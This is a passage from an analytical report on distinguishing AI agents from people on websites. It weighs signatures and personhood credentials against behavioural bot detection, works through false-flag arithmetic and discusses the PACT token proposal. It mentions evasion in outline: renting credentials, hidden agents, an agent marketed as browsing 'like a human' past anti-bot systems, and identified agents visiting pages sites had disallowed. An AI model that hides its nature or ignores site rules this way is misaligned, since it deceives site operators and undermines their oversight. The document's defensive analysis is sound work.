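None of these figures gives the price of lending a personhood credential for one sign-up, which the hotel owner needs to know. Researchers could find it by offering a random sample of holders real money, in amounts chosen at random from $1 to $100, to open one account for a stranger. The issuer could then cancel the credentials used. If almost nobody accepted less than $5, the credential would deter the owner from using strangers. If one holder in ten accepted less than $5, World's 18 million users would include 1.8 million potential lenders at that price.

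A platform could also measure how much lending already happens. It could pick 400 verified accounts at random, ask the holders to come in person, and have each describe what their account had posted that week. An ordinary recheck would miss paid lenders, who can turn up as Travis and Salazar did, but most of them would not know what their accounts had posted. With 400 accounts, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, enough to tell a forum with Idena's 40% from one with 4%.

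## Cryptographic attestation compared with behavioural detection

An operator who rents a credential passes every cryptographic check, so only the account's behaviour can reveal the operator. A behavioural detector, however, may flag an honest agent's rapid form-filling as an attack unless a signature shows whose agent it is. Platforms and regulators have limited money and staff, and people disagree about whether to devote more of them to attestation or to detection.

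In the table, attestation covers both an agent's signature and a person's credential.

| | Attestation | Behavioural detection |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Which key signed a request, or that an enrolled person's credential is in use | How likely it is that software runs an account |
| Whose cooperation it needs | The operator's or the member's, and often an issuer's | Nobody's outside the site |
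| Typical error | Accepting a borrowed credential, or leaving a visitor unsorted | Flagging a person, or missing a careful agent |
| Who suffers from the error | Readers who trust a rented badge, and people who have no credential | People with unusual habits or devices, and harmless bots |
| What happens as AI imitates people better | The signatures still work, but a credential becomes more valuable to rent | Old signals fade, and the site has to find new ones |
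| What it reveals about users | The operator's name, or a code for each member | Posts, timing, typing, mouse movements and device settings |

Neither method shows whether a visitor means harm. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't show that an AI model is acting either, since a plain script can use the same authenticated identity. Identified agents also break rules. About 15% of those fetching pages in Europe reached pages that sites had told them not to visit, according to TollBit, a company that licenses content and monitors bots (PPC Land, 2026). Because the agents were identified, the sites knew whose agents to block.

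Behavioural detectors also have difficulty separating benign agents from malicious ones. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, says that rapid navigation and automated form-filling used to indicate an attack but are now normal for a shopping agent. On its network, the rates of benign and malicious automation differ by only half a percentage point. If that is typical, a shop that knows only that a visitor is software has little basis for deciding whether to let it in.

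### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 5% of them bots, and a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people. The detector catches 47,500 of the 50,000 bots and flags 19,000 of the 950,000 people. Of the 66,500 flagged accounts, 71.4% are bots.

If only 1% of the accounts are bots, the same detector catches 9,500 of them and wrongly flags 19,800 people, so only 32.4% of the 29,300 flagged accounts are bots. The detector's error rates have not changed, but it is now checking far more people.

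A platform that banned every flagged account in the second case would ban two people for each bot. The review forum had reason to ban an account only when it was more than 90% sure the account was a bot, and a flag doesn't give that much certainty in either case. To reach that level when 1% of accounts are bots, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of people, a twentieth of its present rate.

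Successful enforcement makes the next round of flags less reliable. If the platform in the first case banned everyone flagged, 2,500 bots would remain among 931,000 people. If a second scan had the same error rates on the remaining accounts, it would flag 2,375 bots and 18,620 people, so only 11% of the flags would be right. The remaining bots would probably be the hardest to catch, which would lower that figure further.

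If the platform instead asked all 29,300 flagged accounts in the 1% case to complete a one-minute check, the 19,800 people among them would spend a total of 330 hours on it, but most would keep their accounts.

The base rate also depends on what a site counts. Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) built a detector that needs only a site's ordinary logs. It uses the user-agent string and how a visitor handles the favicon, the small icon that browsers show in a tab. On 4.6 million requests, it caught 67.7% of bot traffic and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. TechnologyChecker estimates that bots make up 35.5% of web requests, and at that share 93% of the flags would be right. If bots made only 5% of a site's requests, 54% of the flags would be right. Van Boxem and colleagues propose the detector as a first filter that sends only doubtful requests to a challenge.

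### Perfect scores in the laboratory

Detectors have performed much better in recent experiments. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post on a forum on a purpose-built website. The students moved the mouse along curved paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. A classifier that used both behaviour and browser settings made no mistakes on the test sessions.

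Only about 109 of those test sessions came from people. When a test produces no errors in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which here is 2.7%. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out the 2% rate, at which two in three flags would be wrong on a platform with 1% bots.

The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When it used behaviour alone, its F1 score (1 means no errors, including confusing one agent with another) fell from 0.999 to as low as 0.63 on a task missing from its training. Using browser settings kept the score above 0.93, but an operator can change them. Some developers already compete on avoiding detection. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use, one of the seven agents, markets its ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

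Detectors also need time to observe behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used full browsing sessions to distinguish six kinds of agent from each other, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, the F1 score was just over 0.6. Waiting for more data hardly matters on a review forum, where an account may last for months. But a shop that wants to block a scraper before it copies the prices needs an answer on the first request, which a signature can provide.

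### Who has started signing

A signature identifies only visitors who choose to sign. An unsigned visitor may be a person, an old program whose maintainer doesn't know about signing, or a hidden agent. The draft standard by Meunier and Major lets a site respond to an unsigned request by asking for a signature. An honest agent could then sign, but people and hidden agents would remain unsigned.

Wang and colleagues' test of Cloudflare's free blocking tools shows how a site can end up penalising agents that identify themselves. With both of Cloudflare's controls for AI bots turned on, six of the seven agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself. The study didn't test Cloudflare's paid detection, which may do better.

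Public information about request signing mostly covers which companies do it. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, lists Google, Amazon, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Shopify, which announced in May 2026 that it signs. Listed companies don't necessarily sign every request. Google, for example, has only partly rolled out signing.

Wang and colleagues name four of their seven agents as examples of agents that do not sign: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. OpenAI was therefore signing for one of its agents but not for another. A regulator could order OpenAI and Perplexity to sign everything their agents send. The same order would achieve less with Browser Use or Skyvern, which are open source, because an operator could delete the signing code.

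Incentives might reach some operators that regulators can't. According to CHEQ, Shopify lets authenticated agents make more requests and take certain actions. In the disclosure formula, this raises an agent's benefit from being honest.

These lists don't show how much agent traffic is signed. Since April 2026, Cloudflare's public dashboard has tracked each week how widely websites adopt standards for agents (Cloudflare (2026)), but it doesn't measure signed requests. DataDome (2026) had recorded nearly 8 billion agent requests by early March and warned that most organisations were "flying blind". DataDome sells products meant to address this problem, and its total can include only the agents it recognised.

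### Using proofs to shrink the crowd

Many designers now want to combine the two methods. The site lets through agents that sign and people who hold credentials, and focuses its scrutiny on everyone else. This improves the base rate, because fewer people remain for the detector to misclassify.

On the forum, operators label 120 of the 200 agents and hide 80. Suppose the 120 also sign, so the forum can apply a rule to each operator by name. The table shows the remaining accounts as more of the 800 people obtain credentials. It uses the detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people, and assumes that none of the 80 hidden agents has a credential yet.

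| People with credentials | People without one | Hidden agents' share of silent accounts | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 9.1% | 16 | 83% |
| 50% | 400 | 16.7% | 8 | 90% |
| 90% | 80 | 50% | 1 or 2 | 98% |
| 99% | 8 | 90.9% | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

At half uptake, the flags just reach the forum's 90% standard for a ban, although the detector has not improved at all.

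The hotel owner can weaken this slightly by using a personal credential for one of the ten agents. Suppose operators do the same for eight of the 80 hidden agents, while 400 people hold credentials. If credentials exempt their holders from scrutiny, those eight agents escape detection. If the forum also runs its detector on the 408 credentialed accounts, it flags about eight agents and eight people, so about half of its flags are wrong. A posting limit would suit the flagged accounts better than a ban, since it would barely affect an ordinary reviewer.

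Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a scheme that Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify, would build such limits into the credential. Mozilla (2026) describes a design in which sites vouch for visitors who have something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing, by giving their browsers anonymous tokens. The browser can exchange a token at a second site for a credential with a hidden counter, which the second site raises after good behaviour and lowers after bad. The second site learns only whether the counter is high enough, and it can't link one visit to the next.

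An agent could carry its user's credential, so the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Alternatively, its operator could vouch for it, and each site would decide whether to trust that operator. The site would not have to work out whether a visitor was human.

PACT is better at stopping floods of requests than a handful of false reviews. To protect privacy, the second site can't see who vouched for a visitor, so Mozilla accepts that every newcomer must start with only the access that the weakest source justifies. If the forum accepted phone numbers, the hotel owner could verify ten agents for about $2.60 at the average American price for a fake account. One review from each agent would stay well within any reasonable limit.

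PACT is also still a proposal, and its backers have interests in it. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni present it alongside signatures as the way for welcome agents to gain access to sites, and describe how sites could charge them. All three write for Cloudflare, which offers a gateway for those payments.

### Are people without credentials treated as suspects?

The forum's decision rule justified a brief check on any account with more than about a 9% chance of being a hidden agent, and a ban above 90%. When nobody has a credential, silent accounts are right at the threshold for a check. At half uptake, they are well above it, so the forum would have reason to check all 480 silent accounts without reading any of their posts. At 99% uptake, the chance is 90.9%, and the same rule would justify banning all 88 silent accounts, including eight people who had only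 declined a credential or failed to get one.

The forum can avoid this by refusing to count a missing credential as evidence. Everyone without one then faces the same 2% risk of a wrong flag, however many others get one. With no credentials in use, the forum would need a sign 90 times as common among agents as among people to be 90% sure that an account is an agent. At 90% uptake, a sign nine times as common would be enough. Keeping to the stricter standard would protect 80 people, but the forum would miss some agents it could have removed.

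A post on the blog rud.is (2026) lists legitimate visitors who might have nobody to vouch for them under PACT, including users of Tor (a network that hides where a person connects from), web archives, security researchers and people with unusual browsers. According to the post, a trade in farmed tokens is also likely, and the danger is that the remedy would be to require approved hardware. Mozilla opposes that remedy too, because it would let device makers decide which software people may use.

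Mozilla answers that the scheme would leave visitors without tokens no worse off, because they would get the same CAPTCHAs and login pages as now. But Mozilla also says that bots already solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. Once most visitors had tokens, a site would lose few customers if it made these alternatives harder or removed them. According to Mozilla, people who use private browsing or VPNs, which hide a user's network address, already see more block pages.

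Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) measured how often 10,000 popular websites block harmless software, using the automated browsers with which researchers check sites' privacy and security practices. Sites blocked one common type, which runs without a visible window, 15.2% of the time, and three other set-ups about 7% of the time. Bot detection accounted for 82% of the blocks. The detectors correctly identified the visitors as software, but the blocks left gaps in the research, and 83% of 81 earlier measurement papers had not reported the problem. Signing would help these researchers only at sites willing to admit them once they are identified.

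### Data that would show which approach is holding

Publishing the share of agent traffic that is signed could mislead, because the figure depends on how many unsigned agents the detector finds. Suppose a network receives 1,000 agent visits, 300 of them signed, and its detector finds 600 of the other 700. The network would report that 33% of agent traffic is signed (300 of 900). If agents then learned to imitate people better and the detector found only 200, the reported share would rise to 60% (300 of 500), even though the number of signed visits had not changed.

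To check whether a site's detector is keeping up, independent testers could plant 100 new agents there each month, built without knowledge of the site's defences, and count how many were still active after 30 days. If that number kept rising despite updates to the detector, detection would be falling behind. For personhood credentials, the equivalent warning would be a fall in the price that holders accept for lending them.

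A platform needs to test separately for false flags, using people it knows are human, for example because they enrolled in person. When 1% of accounts are bots, bans require a detector that wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of people. To be confident that a detector meets this limit, the platform would have to run it on about 3,000 of these known humans without a single error. The group should include people who use privacy tools, screen readers or a second language, and the platform should report their results separately, because the average rate could be low even if the rate among them is much higher.
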